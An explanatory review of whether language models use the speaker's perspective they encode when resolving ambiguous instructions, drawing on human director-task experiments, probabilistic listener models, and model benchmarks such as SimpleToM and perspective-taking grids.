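# Whether language models use the context they represent when resolving ambiguous instructions

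## What it means to represent context and to use it

An instruction is ambiguous when its words fit more than one object or action until the listener considers the context. For example, a speaker and a listener sit on opposite sides of a table that holds a small, a medium and a large block. The listener can see all three, but a partition hides the large one from the speaker. If the speaker says "Move the largest block," the words could refer to the large block, which is the largest the listener can see, or the medium block, which is the largest the speaker can see. The speaker very probably means the medium block, since she has no obvious reason to ask for something she cannot see.

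*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on a simplified director task, an experiment psychologists first designed for human listeners. A "director" gives instructions about a set of objects, some of which only the listener can see. The object the director means is the referent, and an object the director cannot see is an occluded object. A listener makes an egocentric choice by picking an occluded object because it fits the words from the listener's own viewpoint. When a language model makes this choice, that does not by itself show that the model lacked information about what the director could see. The model may have represented that information but not used it, given it too little weight, or taken the request to mean something else.

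### What the words leave open

In a scene with a small, a medium and a large block, "move the block" could refer to any of the three. "Largest" is ambiguous in a different way. It picks out one block, but which one depends on the set being compared, and the instruction does not name that set. The largest of {small, medium, large} is the large block, while the largest of {small, medium} is the medium one. Context is information outside the words of an instruction that bears on its meaning, and here it supplies the set.

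Context includes what the speaker knows and what has been said earlier, as well as what she can see. If she put the large block behind the partition herself a minute ago, she could well mean that one when she says "the largest block", even though she can't see it. Earlier talk matters because people in conversation settle on temporary conventions for naming things, which *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents* (Kronmüller and Guerra, 2020) describes. An expression that looks ambiguous to an outsider can therefore be fully informative to the people talking. For example, two people who have been calling the medium block "the largest" all morning will go on understanding each other.

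Psychologists use the term "common ground" for what a speaker and listener both know and know that they share. The small and medium blocks are in the common ground, while the large block, which only the listener can see, is in the listener's privileged ground. The listener cannot assume that these two categories cover everything in the scene. *The division of labor in communication* (2018) adds a third category, the things only the speaker can see, which in a cluttered room may include a larger block than any the listener has noticed.

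### What a model receives and computes

A language model takes text and computes a score for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. It picks one, usually a high-scoring one, adds it to the text and repeats. A vision-language model also takes images, which it turns into lists of numbers and processes together with the text.

For the block scene, *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a rendered picture of numbered cubes, a partition and a director figure, with a short text. The text contains the rule that the director can see a block only when nothing stands between the block and the director's eyes, the request "move the largest block", and a question about which number the model will move. The basic version of the text doesn't list the blocks that the director sees, so the model has to work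 that out from the picture. The model answers by writing a number, and no block is physically moved.

Activations are the numbers that the model computes between the input and the scores. The model has a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of these numbers for each token. The list is 2,880 numbers long in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose decisions Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. If the model has inferred that the partition hides the large block from the speaker, that information must be somewhere in these lists, but none of the numbers is labeled with what it represents.

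### Encoding and using

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare the meanings of "represent" across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. They separate four things that can be true of a state inside a system: it carries information about the world, the information is useful for the task at hand, the information is in a format that later stages of the system can read, and the state plays a causal part in what the system does. The loosest definition requires only the first, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement, while the strictest excludes any state that plays no causal part.

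Some definitions of representation made for language models are strict. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes them, Harding's 2023 criteria require both that a pattern of activations carries information about a feature and that the system uses this information for its task. That definition is defensible, but it would make the present question empty, because a model would by definition use everything it represents. Here, "represent" therefore means the same as "encode", which is to carry information in the activations in a form that a researcher can recover, whether or not the model uses it.

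The phrase "in a form that a researcher can recover" needs a strict reading. The picture of the table contains everything needed to work out what the speaker sees, so in a weak sense the raw pixels already carry that information. Baker and colleagues give the retina as the classic case. Its signals carry the identity of an object, but that identity becomes easy to read off only after much further processing. Researchers usually require that a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a piece of information from activations, can recover the information by simple means.

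A model uses encoded information if changing that information changes its output. Suppose a researcher could change only one thing in the model's activations, replacing "the speaker does not see the large block" with "the speaker sees the large block". If this changed how strongly the model favored one block over the other, the model was using the information. If it changed nothing, the model was not using the information for that request, even if a probe could easily read it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for grammar in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if the property can be extracted from it but the model may not rely on it. They argue that a model can only use information that is extractable, but that extractability does not establish use.

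A system can use information in this sense and use it badly. Baker and colleagues mention people who put on prism glasses, which shift the visual scene, and at first reach to the side of the object they want. Their visual system still carries information about where the object is, and that information guides the hand, but to the wrong place.

### Four explanations of a wrong choice

Suppose the model moves the large block. It may never have encoded the context, perhaps because it missed the partition, placed it beside the block instead of in front of it, or failed to work out what the table looks like from the far side. It may also have falsely encoded that the speaker sees all three blocks. In either case, nothing in its activations could have led it to choose the medium block.

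A model may instead represent the context without using it. For example, it could work out the speaker's view while processing the picture and still compute "largest" over every block in the picture. Research on people makes a similar distinction. In *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020) follow an account that splits understanding another mind into calculating what the other person sees or thinks, storing the result, and using it. They divide the last stage into two parts. The listener has to be guided by the director's perspective instead of their own, and also has to work out how that perspective limits what the words can refer to. A listener can know that the director sees only two blocks and still not infer that "the largest" refers to the larger of those two.

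Context may also affect a model's scores without changing its answer, because something else outweighs it. This effect appears in the logit margin, the difference between the scores that the model gives to two possible answers just before it picks one. Suppose, for illustration, that the large block leads the medium one by 4 when the activations carry "the speaker sees it", and by 1 when they carry "the speaker does not see it". If these were the only two possible answers, the standard conversion of scores into probabilities, 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), would give the large block about 98% in the first case and 73% in the second. A model that always takes the higher-scoring answer would move the large block in both cases, so its choice would not reveal the effect of the context.

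In theory, a human listener can also give the speaker's perspective real weight and still make an egocentric choice. This is possible under what *Grammatical Perspective-Taking in Comprehension and Production* calls simultaneous integration, the view that a listener considers several perspectives jointly and weighs each pairing of a perspective with a meaning.

The remaining possibility is that the model read the request differently from the tester. Guo and colleagues spelled out the possible readings in a codebook, which they used to classify the written reasoning of two models. "The largest block" can mean the largest that the director sees, the largest in the model's own view, a block that the director knows about but cannot see now, or, since the cubes in the pictures carry numbers, the block with the largest digit. The wording of the closing question also matters, because "Which number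 does the director mean?" is about the speaker's intention, while "Which number will you move?" is about the model's own action. The answer key also depends on a particular reading. Guo and colleagues rank the cubes by edge length, although a nearer cube can look bigger to the director than a larger one farther away. In 19 of the 160 main scenes, the block that looks largest from the director's side is not the one in the key.

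This last explanation is hard to distinguish from idle context. If a model interprets the request as being about the largest block in its own view, the director's view is irrelevant, so altering the model's encoding of that view would not change its choice. The same would be true of a model that interpreted the request as intended but failed to apply the view it had encoded. Only changing the request can distinguish the two. One way is to state that the director's words refer only to blocks the director can see, and check whether the egocentric choices stop. Even this test is not conclusive, because the added sentence might also prompt a model to use information it would otherwise have left idle.

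A model that correctly moves the medium block may have worked out what the speaker sees, or it may have followed a shortcut. If the partition hides the largest block in every scene of a test, the rule "take the second largest" always gives the right answer without any reference to the speaker. The rule fails in scenes where the partition hides the middle or smallest block instead. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls for a different shortcut, always swapping left and right, by having the director say "from your point of view" on some trials and "from my point of view" on others.

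This worry predates the tests on models. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, argued that people can do the task perfectly by selective attention alone, which here would mean attending to the blocks in the open and ignoring the rest. Santiesteban, Shah and colleagues (2014), in *Mentalizing or submentalizing in a communication task?*, tested whether listeners might rely on the spatial coding of objects, without representing what the director sees. Some experiments include a version with no director, in which participants ignore any object in a slot with a grey background (*Seeing Through Other Eyes* describes one). The correct objects are the same in this version, but participants don't have to consider anyone's view to choose them.

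### Which observation bears on which explanation

Researchers can make four kinds of observation. They can ask the model to state the context with a report question, such as "which blocks can the speaker see?" They can also record the model's choice, train a probe on its activations, or intervene on those activations. In activation patching, for example, they copy in activations from a run on another scene and observe how the output changes.

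| Observation | Explanation it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Report: the model names the blocks that the speaker sees | A correct report counts against "never encoded" | Whether the information affects the choice |
| Choice: the model moves the large or the medium block | None by itself; a choice that changes when the request is clearer points to "read differently" | Whether a right choice came from a shortcut |
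| Probe: a classifier recovers the speaker's view from the activations | Success counts against "never encoded" | Whether the model uses what the probe finds |
| Intervention: a researcher alters the encoded view and measures the logit margin | Separates "no part" from "outweighed" | Whether the model read the request as intended |

In the lower half of this table, failures are weaker evidence than successes. A probe that finds nothing may have targeted the wrong layer or the wrong format, and so may an edit that changes nothing. Okcu and colleagues state that an ineffective edit does not show that the model does not use the information, since the edit may have missed the numbers that matter.

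Reports also raise the problem of when to ask for them. If the model answers the report question in the same conversation as it makes its choice, the question may alter the choice. Guo and colleagues designed their experiments to measure that influence. Okcu and colleagues keep the question from affecting the choice by querying their model in separate runs, but then the report and the action come from different computations. A model that can name the speaker's two blocks when asked may not have worked them out when it chose its action.

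## How people resolve instructions from a speaker who sees less

Adults following a speaker's instructions sometimes reach for an object she cannot see, even when they have just hidden it from her themselves. They know what she can see, so the mistake looks like a human case of representing context without using it. Psychologists still disagree about whether that description is right. Some attribute the mistake to the listener's habits, while others attribute it to the wording of the instruction or the design of the task.

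### The grid and the small candle

*Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) describes the experiments that set the pattern for later studies. A vertical grid of 16 slots stood on a table between two people. One person, the director, had a photograph of how the objects in the grid should end up and told the other, the listener, what to move where. The listener could see into every slot, but the director could not see into two to four of them because they were closed on the director's side.

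The experimenters took care that listeners understood this. The photograph had the same slots blocked out, which made it clear that only objects visible to both people were part of the game. The two players also swapped roles for one practice trial. Listeners did not know that the director was a research assistant with a script. They believed the roles had been assigned at random, and the assistant made occasional left-right mistakes to keep up that impression.

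Each round included one critical instruction. In one round, the grid held three candles, and the smallest was in a slot the director could not see into. The director said, "Now put the small candle above it." He could only mean the smaller of the two candles he could see, but the listener could see an even smaller one. In a control version of the same round, a toy monkey replaced the hidden candle, so the instruction fit only one object. Each of the 20 participants did six rounds with a misleading hidden object and six without.

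A headband camera recorded where the listeners looked. On average, they looked at the occluded slot 1.01 times, for a total of 420 milliseconds, when it held a candle, and 0.65 times, for a total of 178 milliseconds, when it held something like the monkey. When it held a candle, they first looked at it more than half a second before they first looked at the candle the director meant. Their median time to settle on the right candle rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds when the occluded slot also held a candle.

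Listeners reached for the occluded object, as well as looking at it, in 23% of the misleading rounds and in none of the control rounds. They stopped before moving it in 6% of the misleading rounds, and in the other 17% they picked it up and moved it.

Keysar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 new participants to test whether the earlier listeners had failed to register which slots were closed. This time the closed slots stayed in the same place throughout, and the listeners put the objects into them themselves. They still reached for the occluded object in 20% of the misleading rounds and grabbed it in 15%. This nearly rules out the explanation that these listeners never encoded the context.

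In Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, the listener hid an object in a bag, so that only the listener knew what it was. When the director's description of a visible object fit the hidden object better, listeners often thought the director meant the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag. In a second experiment, listeners believed that the director was wrong about what the bag contained, and they made the same mistake. Keysar, Lin and Barr conclude that adults can tell their own beliefs from other people's when they reflect on it, but do not routinely use that ability when they interpret what someone says. The ability to reason about what others see, know and believe is usually called "theory of mind".

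### How often people choose the occluded object

Human error rates vary. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports the rates from the 2003 experiment alongside those from its own two online replications, in which pairs of ordinary participants typed messages to each other. Directors had to send the exact 2003 wording on the critical trials in one replication and could write what they liked in the other.

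| Experiment | Who chose the critical words | Response to the occluded object | Same slot, harmless object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keysar and colleagues, 2000, first experiment | Script | Reached for it in 23% of trials, moved it in 17% | None |
| Keysar and colleagues, 2000, listener hid the objects | Script | Reached for it in 20% of trials, grabbed it in 15% | One reach |
| Keysar and colleagues, 2003, object in a bag | Script | Tried to move it in 30% of trials | None |
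| Hawkins and Goodman, first replication | Script | Tried to move it in 43% of trials | 2% |
| Hawkins and Goodman, second replication | Director | Tried to move it in 24% of trials | None |

People look much worse when the same data are summarized by the share of participants who made at least one error. In the 2003 experiment, 71% of participants tried to move the hidden object at least once in four opportunities, and in the scripted replication 93% did. Hawkins and Goodman point out that this share could reach 100% even if every participant erred only on the same difficult item. In their scripted replication, participants made errors on "the eraser" in six of eight cases, with a whiteboard eraser in view and a pencil eraser hidden. On "the mouse", with a computer mouse in view and a toy mouse hidden, they made errors in one of seven. When Hawkins and Goodman left out the three hardest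 items, the share of participants with at least one error dropped from 93% to 43%.

The hard items tend to be those where the words fit the hidden object better than the visible one. "The tape," for example, is a natural name for the hidden roll of sticky tape but a slightly odd one for the visible cassette. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus had raised this objection in 2008, and Hawkins and Goodman tested it by asking 20 judges to rate how well each description fit each object. The scripted descriptions fit the hidden object as well as the intended one or better, and errors were more frequent when the hidden object fit better. These error rates therefore measure how listeners weigh the speaker's view against a description that favors the wrong object, which is a harder test than choosing between two equally good candidates.

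Unscripted directors described their targets more precisely, and listeners made fewer errors. Most of the remaining errors came from two items, the erasers and a pair of hairbrushes, one round and one flat. Many directors said "hair brush" instead of "brush", which is more precise but still fits both hairbrushes. Without those two items, the error rate was 10%.

Researchers later moved the task onto a computer screen, with a drawn figure behind the grid as the director, to find out where people go wrong. Apperly, Carroll and colleagues (2010), in *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, found in two experiments that having to switch between perspectives did not change how often people failed to take the speaker's view into account. In a third, people made more errors when they interpreted instructions by the speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule, as in the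 no-director versions with grey slots. Apperly and colleagues concluded that adults switch perspectives efficiently but have difficulty using what another person knows to interpret what that person says.

According to Rubio-Fernández, Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010) also found that participants did worse when there was a director. The title of their paper states that the use of theory of mind "continues to develop in late adolescence". Begeer and colleagues (2010) compared people with high-functioning autism and typically developing controls. Rubio-Fernández counts their study among the many in which participants considered the occluded object, and sometimes reached for it, before picking up the right one. Researchers who give the task to language models compare the models' results with those of these experiments.

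Santiesteban and colleagues objected to the comparison with a rule, which looks like good evidence that reasoning about a mind takes extra effort. They argued that only the director version also requires people to work out where objects lie relative to something else in the scene. When they replaced the drawn director with a picture of a camera, performance was similar to that with the director, in adults with and without autism. They concluded that people had not been thinking about the director's mind at all. Rubio-Fernández answers that neither a camera nor a drawing has a mind unless the participant pretends it does, and compares the method to testing a tennis player against a wall. That is a fair criticism of everyone who used drawn directors, including Apperly and colleagues.

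### Where listeners look as the words arrive

Listeners take two or three seconds to choose an object, and may correct a first impression in that time. Eye-tracking shows the earlier stages of this process, because people tend to look at an object as soon as they suspect the speaker is naming it. Researchers disagree about whether common ground affects these first looks or only the later correction.

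Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) found that a speaker's mistaken belief affected listeners' interpretation early. In their second experiment, which Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, an experimenter gave the speaker the wrong name for an object, and the speaker repeated it to a listener who knew it was wrong. A listener who relied on the speaker's belief could identify the target of the instructions sooner than one who relied on what they saw, and listeners' eye movements showed that they did identify it sooner.

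Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008) tested whether listeners consider the speaker's view when they interpret size words like "small", which speakers normally add to tell two objects of the same kind apart. Suppose a display holds a large and a small toy duck and a large and a small box. When a speaker who sees all four begins "the small ...", she could mean either the small duck or the small box, so the listener has to wait for the noun. If the large box is hidden from her, she sees only one box and has no reason to call it small. A listener who takes her view into account can then identify the duck from the word "small" alone. Listeners did look more at the duck while hearing "small" when the large box was hidden from the speaker than when she could see it.

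Barr (2008) argued that listeners "anticipate but do not integrate common ground". On this account, listeners expect the speaker to mention something she can see, but when they hear the word, its sound brings to mind every matching object, whether or not she can see it. Keysar and colleagues had already observed this anticipation in their second experiment. In the five seconds before the critical instruction, listeners looked more at shared objects than at occluded ones (0.18 against 0.05 looks on average), but they still considered the occluded object once they heard its description.

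This complicates the eye-tracking evidence, because a listener who is already looking at the shared objects when the word begins will still be looking at them a moment later. A difference in where listeners look during the word may therefore be left over from the earlier expectation. Researchers handle this problem in different ways.

Mozuraitis and colleagues (2015) found a case in which the speaker's ignorance seemed not to help listeners. They showed listeners a candle that looked like a lightbulb. On hearing "pick up the candy", listeners are briefly drawn to a candle, because the two words begin alike. If the speaker thinks the candle is a lightbulb, she would not call it a candle, so listeners should be able to dismiss it. Barr and colleagues report no evidence that they did. Objects hidden from the speaker's view still attracted looks, but less often.

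In the usual director task, the speaker knows less than the listener but has no false beliefs. Barr and colleagues studied what happens when the speaker's view conflicts with the listener's. In their experiments, both look at the same screen, and the speaker silently prepares a description of one of the pictures. After she turns away, the listener sees one of the other pictures change into something else.

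For example, a speaker might prepare "the large bone" while the screen shows a large bone, a small bone, a large envelope and a raincloud. The raincloud then turns into a small envelope. The speaker saw only one pair that differed in size, the bones, so "large" was enough to identify the target. The listener now sees two such pairs, bones and envelopes, and going by that display would have to wait for the noun. Barr and colleagues chose which picture changed, so they could show each person either one such pair or two. The first experiment used letters and other symbols, the second used drawings, and each had 32 listeners. These were the mean response times in milliseconds.

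| Pairs the speaker saw | Pairs the listener saw | Symbols | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 1,074 | 963 |
| One | Two | 1,234 | 1,075 |
| Two | One | 1,222 | 1,088 |
| Two | Two | 1,109 | 1,034 |

Listeners who relied only on common ground should be quick whenever the speaker saw one pair, and egocentric listeners should be quick whenever they themselves saw one pair. If listeners combined the two views, their response times in the middle rows should fall between those in the first and last rows. In both experiments, however, listeners were slowest in the middle rows. Their eye movements followed a similar pattern. With the drawings, looks to the target gained on looks to its competitor during the size word only when both people saw a single pair.

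In the first experiment, which used symbols, whenever the views conflicted, the listener also had to remember the old display and the speaker was facing away. Either of these could have contributed to the slowdown. The second experiment, which used drawings, controlled for both. A picture changed and the speaker faced away on every trial, but on half of the critical trials the change did not affect the number of pairs. The slowdown remained on the trials where the change did affect that number.

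Listeners kept track of what the speaker believed. On some additional trials, the speaker's description no longer matched the screen, so listeners could only find the right picture by remembering which one had changed. They got 96.6% of these trials right in the first experiment and 97.7% in the second. They could use the speaker's outdated view when they had to, but it did not speed them up during the half second in which it would have helped.

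Barr and colleagues offer two explanations and cannot decide between them. Listeners may notice that the views differ in a way that matters and cautiously wait for the noun, or they may be unable to work out what "large" implies under two incompatible views at once. Barr and colleagues had not planned the comparison of the middle rows with the last, and they wrote that others should replicate the first experiment. The result also does not overturn the finding about the ducks and boxes, where the speaker's view was incomplete but not false.

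### Egocentric start or expectation

Keysar and colleagues explained their results by an egocentric heuristic, in which listeners consider whatever fits the words from where they sit and use their knowledge of the speaker to correct their interpretation. Epley and colleagues (2004) generalized this idea, proposing that people anchor on their own perspective and adjust toward the other person's until the answer seems good enough. The early looks at the occluded candle and the long delay before the right choice fit this account. It also fits Lin, Keysar and Epley's (2010) finding that people become more egocentric when they have something else to keep in mind.

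Considering only one's own view at first would be somewhat reasonable, because it takes little effort, speakers usually choose words that suit their listeners, and misunderstandings in conversation are normally easy to correct. Keysar and colleagues claimed less than the slogan "egocentric first" implies. They wrote that their data fit two theories equally well. Knowledge of the speaker's view might play no part in the first search for a referent, or it might make objects hidden from the speaker less likely to come to mind without excluding them.

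The experiment with the ducks and boxes is hard to reconcile with the theory that knowledge plays no part at first, because listeners interpreted a size word differently depending on what the speaker could see. It also counts against anticipation without integration, unless the difference carried over from before listeners heard the word. That account does explain why listeners tested in 2000 prepared for a shared object and then considered an occluded one anyway. But it also implies that only the number of pairs on the listener's own screen would matter in the experiments with changing pictures. Barr, who had proposed the account, reports with colleagues that this was not the case.

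### Weighing two sets of objects

Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016) proposed that listeners consider both sets of objects from the start, the shared ones and everything in their own view, and give each a weight. *The division of labor in communication*, which builds on their model, describes it as a probabilistic mixture. In its simplest form, a mixture of this kind is

P(object) = w × P_shared(object) + (1 − w) × P_own(object).

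Here P_shared is the probability that the words refer to the object if only shared objects count, P_own is the probability if everything the listener sees counts, and w is a number between 0 and 1. A listener with w = 1 relies entirely on common ground, and one with w = 0 is entirely egocentric.

For "Move the largest block" in the block scene, P_shared is 1 for the medium block and P_own is 1 for the large one. With an invented weight of 0.6 on P_shared, the medium block gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and the large block gets 0.4. A listener who always picks the more probable block would move the medium one, while a listener who picks each block in proportion to its probability would move the large one four times in ten.

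If the speaker says only "Move the block", the words fit every block equally. The small and medium blocks then have a probability of 1/2 each under the shared set, and all three blocks have 1/3 each under the listener's own view. With the same weight of 0.4 on the listener's own view, the large block gets 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13, and the other two get about 0.43 each. The superlative makes the scene so misleading because it puts all of the probability from the listener's own view on the one block that the speaker cannot see.

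Under the formula, error rates can also differ between items when the weight stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener who ignored the speaker's view would take "the tape" to mean the sticky tape with probability 0.9 and the cassette with probability 0.1, and would be evenly split over "the mouse". With w = 0.6, the probability of choosing the hidden object is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the tape and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the mouse. Error rates among Hawkins and Goodman's participants differed between items in this direction, so a high error rate on one item does not by itself mean that listeners cared less about the speaker's view.

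The best evidence for the model is that it fits earlier results better when it weights the two perspectives about equally than when it counts only one. This weighting also explains how some experiments found traces of the speaker's view in listeners' first looks while others found traces of the listener's own. In the terms used for language model errors, a listener who weighs both perspectives and still moves the large block has used the context, but something else outweighed it.

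The main evidence against the model comes from the changing pictures. Averaging two views should produce a response time between the times for each view alone, but Barr and colleagues found slower responses than that. The model also does not explain why the weight should be 0.5 in one situation and something else when the listener is distracted or in a hurry.

### Ignoring the occluded slots

If selective attention is enough for the task, as Rubio-Fernández argues, the eye-tracking data can also be read differently. A listener who ignores the closed slots could score well on the usual measures of perspective-taking without considering the director's perspective, while one who glances at an occluded object may be keeping track of what the director does not know. The task is also artificial, because participants must suppress the generally correct assumption that people know about more than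 they can see at a given moment, and treat the director as ignorant of everything behind the partitions.

To tell the two kinds of listener apart, Rubio-Fernández ran the task with 21 pairs of students on two computers. Each student saw a grid of four cells, one of them grey. The grey cell contained an object on the listener's screen and was empty on the director's. Halfway through, the experimenter secretly moved the grey cell on the director's screen. The director now saw an orange fish and a blue fish, so she asked for "the orange fish". The listener still saw the blue fish in the grey cell and believed the director could not see it. A listener who was thinking about the director's view should have wondered why she mentioned the color.

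Sixteen of the 21 listeners became suspicious that the director sometimes knew what was in the grey cell, and all 16 could give examples. They looked at the grey cell less with practice in the first half, then more again in the second. Four listeners noticed nothing odd and reported trying to ignore the grey cell. The remaining listener noticed the extra detail but thought the director was just being helpful. All 21 clicked on the right objects throughout, so one cannot tell from their choices who had been reasoning about the director and who had been ignoring a cell.

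The evidence for suspicion comes mainly from a questionnaire after the task, which directly asked listeners whether they suspected that the director could see into the grey cell. That may have encouraged some people to say yes, but it would not explain why they started looking at the cell more often before anyone had asked. Only five listeners were unsuspicious, which is too few for a reliable analysis of their eye movements, as Rubio-Fernández acknowledges. The experiment shows that many people actively follow what a director knows, and that perfect choices are possible without doing so. It does not show how many of the people who reached for the candle in 2000 were doing either.

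In a follow-up, Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger (*A new Director task*) asked 40 people online to estimate, from a speaker's wording, how likely she was to know about the object in the grey cell. They modeled a listener who jointly infers what the speaker means and what she knows by considering how probable her words would be under each combination of the two. For example, a speaker is more likely to say "the orange fish" if she can also see a blue one.

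*A Dual-Route RSA Model of Pragmatic Inference*, by Seghi, Friedrich and colleagues, proposes that each listener mixes this kind of reasoning with the less effortful strategy of considering only the shared objects. Unlike the mixture Heller, Parisien and Stevenson described, this one has no egocentric component. The two strategies usually lead to the same choice, so Seghi and colleagues plan to distinguish them by response times and by whether listeners become suspicious. They expect people who first have to work out for themselves which cell the speaker cannot see to keep reasoning about her afterwards.

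### Dividing the effort with the speaker

Hawkins and Goodman start from what a sensible speaker would say. A director who faces closed slots knows that they may hide an object that also fits a short description. Suppose the speaker in the block scene thinks there is an even chance that a larger block is behind the partition. If she says "the largest block" to someone who interprets her literally, she can expect to get the block she wants only half the time. "The block next to the lamp" takes a few more words but identifies the right block whether or not a larger one is hidden, as long as they can both see the lamp.

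Listeners who expect this kind of care from a speaker have less reason to check what she can see. They can take the object that best fits her words, since a careful speaker would have made sure it was the right one. But the scripted director says "the small candle" where a real speaker would have said more. On this account, listeners pick the wrong candle partly because they reasonably expect the director to choose her words carefully.

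*The division of labor in communication*, by Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, combines this idea with the weighing model by letting the listener set the weight w. Paying more attention to the speaker's view improves accuracy but takes effort, and the improvement is small if the speaker is reliably precise. In simulations, the best compromise between accuracy and effort was an intermediate weight, which is roughly what Heller, Parisien and Stevenson had found by fitting data.

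Two experiments tested the predictions. In the first, speakers gave more informative descriptions when part of the display was hidden from them than when they could see everything. The second repeated the 2003 task with scripted and unscripted directors. The scripted instructions were less informative than listeners would at first expect. Listeners made fewer errors over time, which the paper attributes to their learning that this director gave less information than she should. Practice alone could also reduce errors, so the decline is weaker evidence than the difference between scripted and unscripted wording.

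The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Keysar and colleagues also thought that listeners can be lax because speakers adapt to them. The disagreement is over whether this laxness is a fixed habit or a policy that listeners revise when a partner proves unreliable. Expecting a careful speaker explains why a listener would skip checking what the director can see, but it does not make the occluded candle a sensible choice, because a director who cannot see a candle is not asking for it, however badly he describes the one he wants.

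### Knowledge as a cue in written sentences

This kind of inference doesn't require a grid or a line of sight. In "Sophie told Amanda that she likes learning new languages", readers almost always take "she" to be Sophie. In "Sophie asked Amanda if she likes learning new languages", they take "she" to be Amanda. People tell others what they know and ask about what the other person knows, and each woman knows her own tastes best.

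Simovic and Chambers (2024), in *Exploring the flexibility of perspective reasoning*, showed that this result doesn't come from the verbs alone, through a rule that "told" points to the first name and "asked" to the second. Adding sentences before the critical one could make readers reverse their usual choice although the verb stayed the same. A second experiment changed only who the characters were. In "Max asked his son Gerald if he understood the assignment correctly", "he" is probably Gerald, who presumably knows whether he understood it. If Gerald is Max's tutor, "he" is probably Max, because a tutor can judge whether his student understood.

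These sentences also lack the conflict that makes the director task difficult. The reader is not part of the conversation between Sophie and Amanda and has no private view that favors the wrong answer. People can therefore be very good at using a character's knowledge to interpret a pronoun and still reach for the occluded candle in the director task.

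## Tests that ask a model what someone sees and then ask it to act

Language models can often tell what a person knows and still get wrong what that person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measures this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and whether paying would be reasonable. Shoppers can't see into a closed can, so the correct answers are that Mary is unaware of the mold, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable.

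The stories avoid words like "see" and "notice", so the model has to infer what each character could know. They cover ten kinds of situation, including flaws in second-hand goods and the contents of locked devices. GPT and Claude models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. These are the scores of six of the 21 models, in percent.

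| Model | Is the character aware? | What will the character do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The scores in the last column are hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on a question with two possible answers, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In most of the stories, it judged the character's action unreasonable, although any uninformed person would have done the same. It may have failed to apply what it knew about the character, but "Was that reasonable?" can also mean "Was that a good idea, given what is in the can?" The question about behavior doesn't have this second meaning, so the middle column is better evidence.

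In one test question, Emily has a venomous snake in her closed toolbox, and her neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbor's main concern would be safety and wrongly predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control. Its reasoning did not address whether he could know about the snake.

Gu and colleagues also gave three models a reminder made up of the awareness question and the model's own answer to it. GPT-4o's score on behavior rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, Llama's from 58.2% to 89.5% and Claude's from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to think step by step helped less, raising GPT-4o to 62.8% and Claude to 77.2% and leaving Llama about where it was. The reminder puts the answer in front of the model and, as Gu and colleagues point out, also hints that awareness matters. This experiment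 can't separate the two effects.

In SimpleToM, the model predicts what a character in a story will do. No character gives it an instruction, and it has no view of its own that competes with the character's. A model could predict these actions well and still misread an instruction from someone who sees less than it does, so SimpleToM bears only indirectly on ambiguous instructions.

### Grids with blocked cells

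In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models in the role of listener. Each model received grids of 16 cells, some with an opaque back that hid the contents from a user on the far side. The user asked for an item, such as "the largest star", and the model answered with the coordinates of a cell. In some grids, an item that matched the wording of the request was in a cell the user could not see into. Each grid came as a picture and as a text table in which the word "BLOCKED" marked the cells with opaque backs.

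The most striking results come from trials in which the user described an item by its position as seen from the user's own side. Prunty and colleagues fitted a regression to the answers and estimated that o3's accuracy fell from 97% to 37% when an occluded item competed with the intended one. GPT-4o's fell from 45% to 13%. Half of the position words were "leftmost" and "rightmost", which mean opposite things to a user and a model facing each other, so trials with a competing occluded item often contained a second difficulty. The models did better on the trials without these two words.

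| Model | Position words, no occluded competitor | Position words, occluded competitor | No left-right trials, no occluded competitor | No left-right trials, occluded competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 8% | 74% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 13% | 61% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 66% | 17% | 93% | 50% |
| o3 | 97% | 37% | 98% | 59% |

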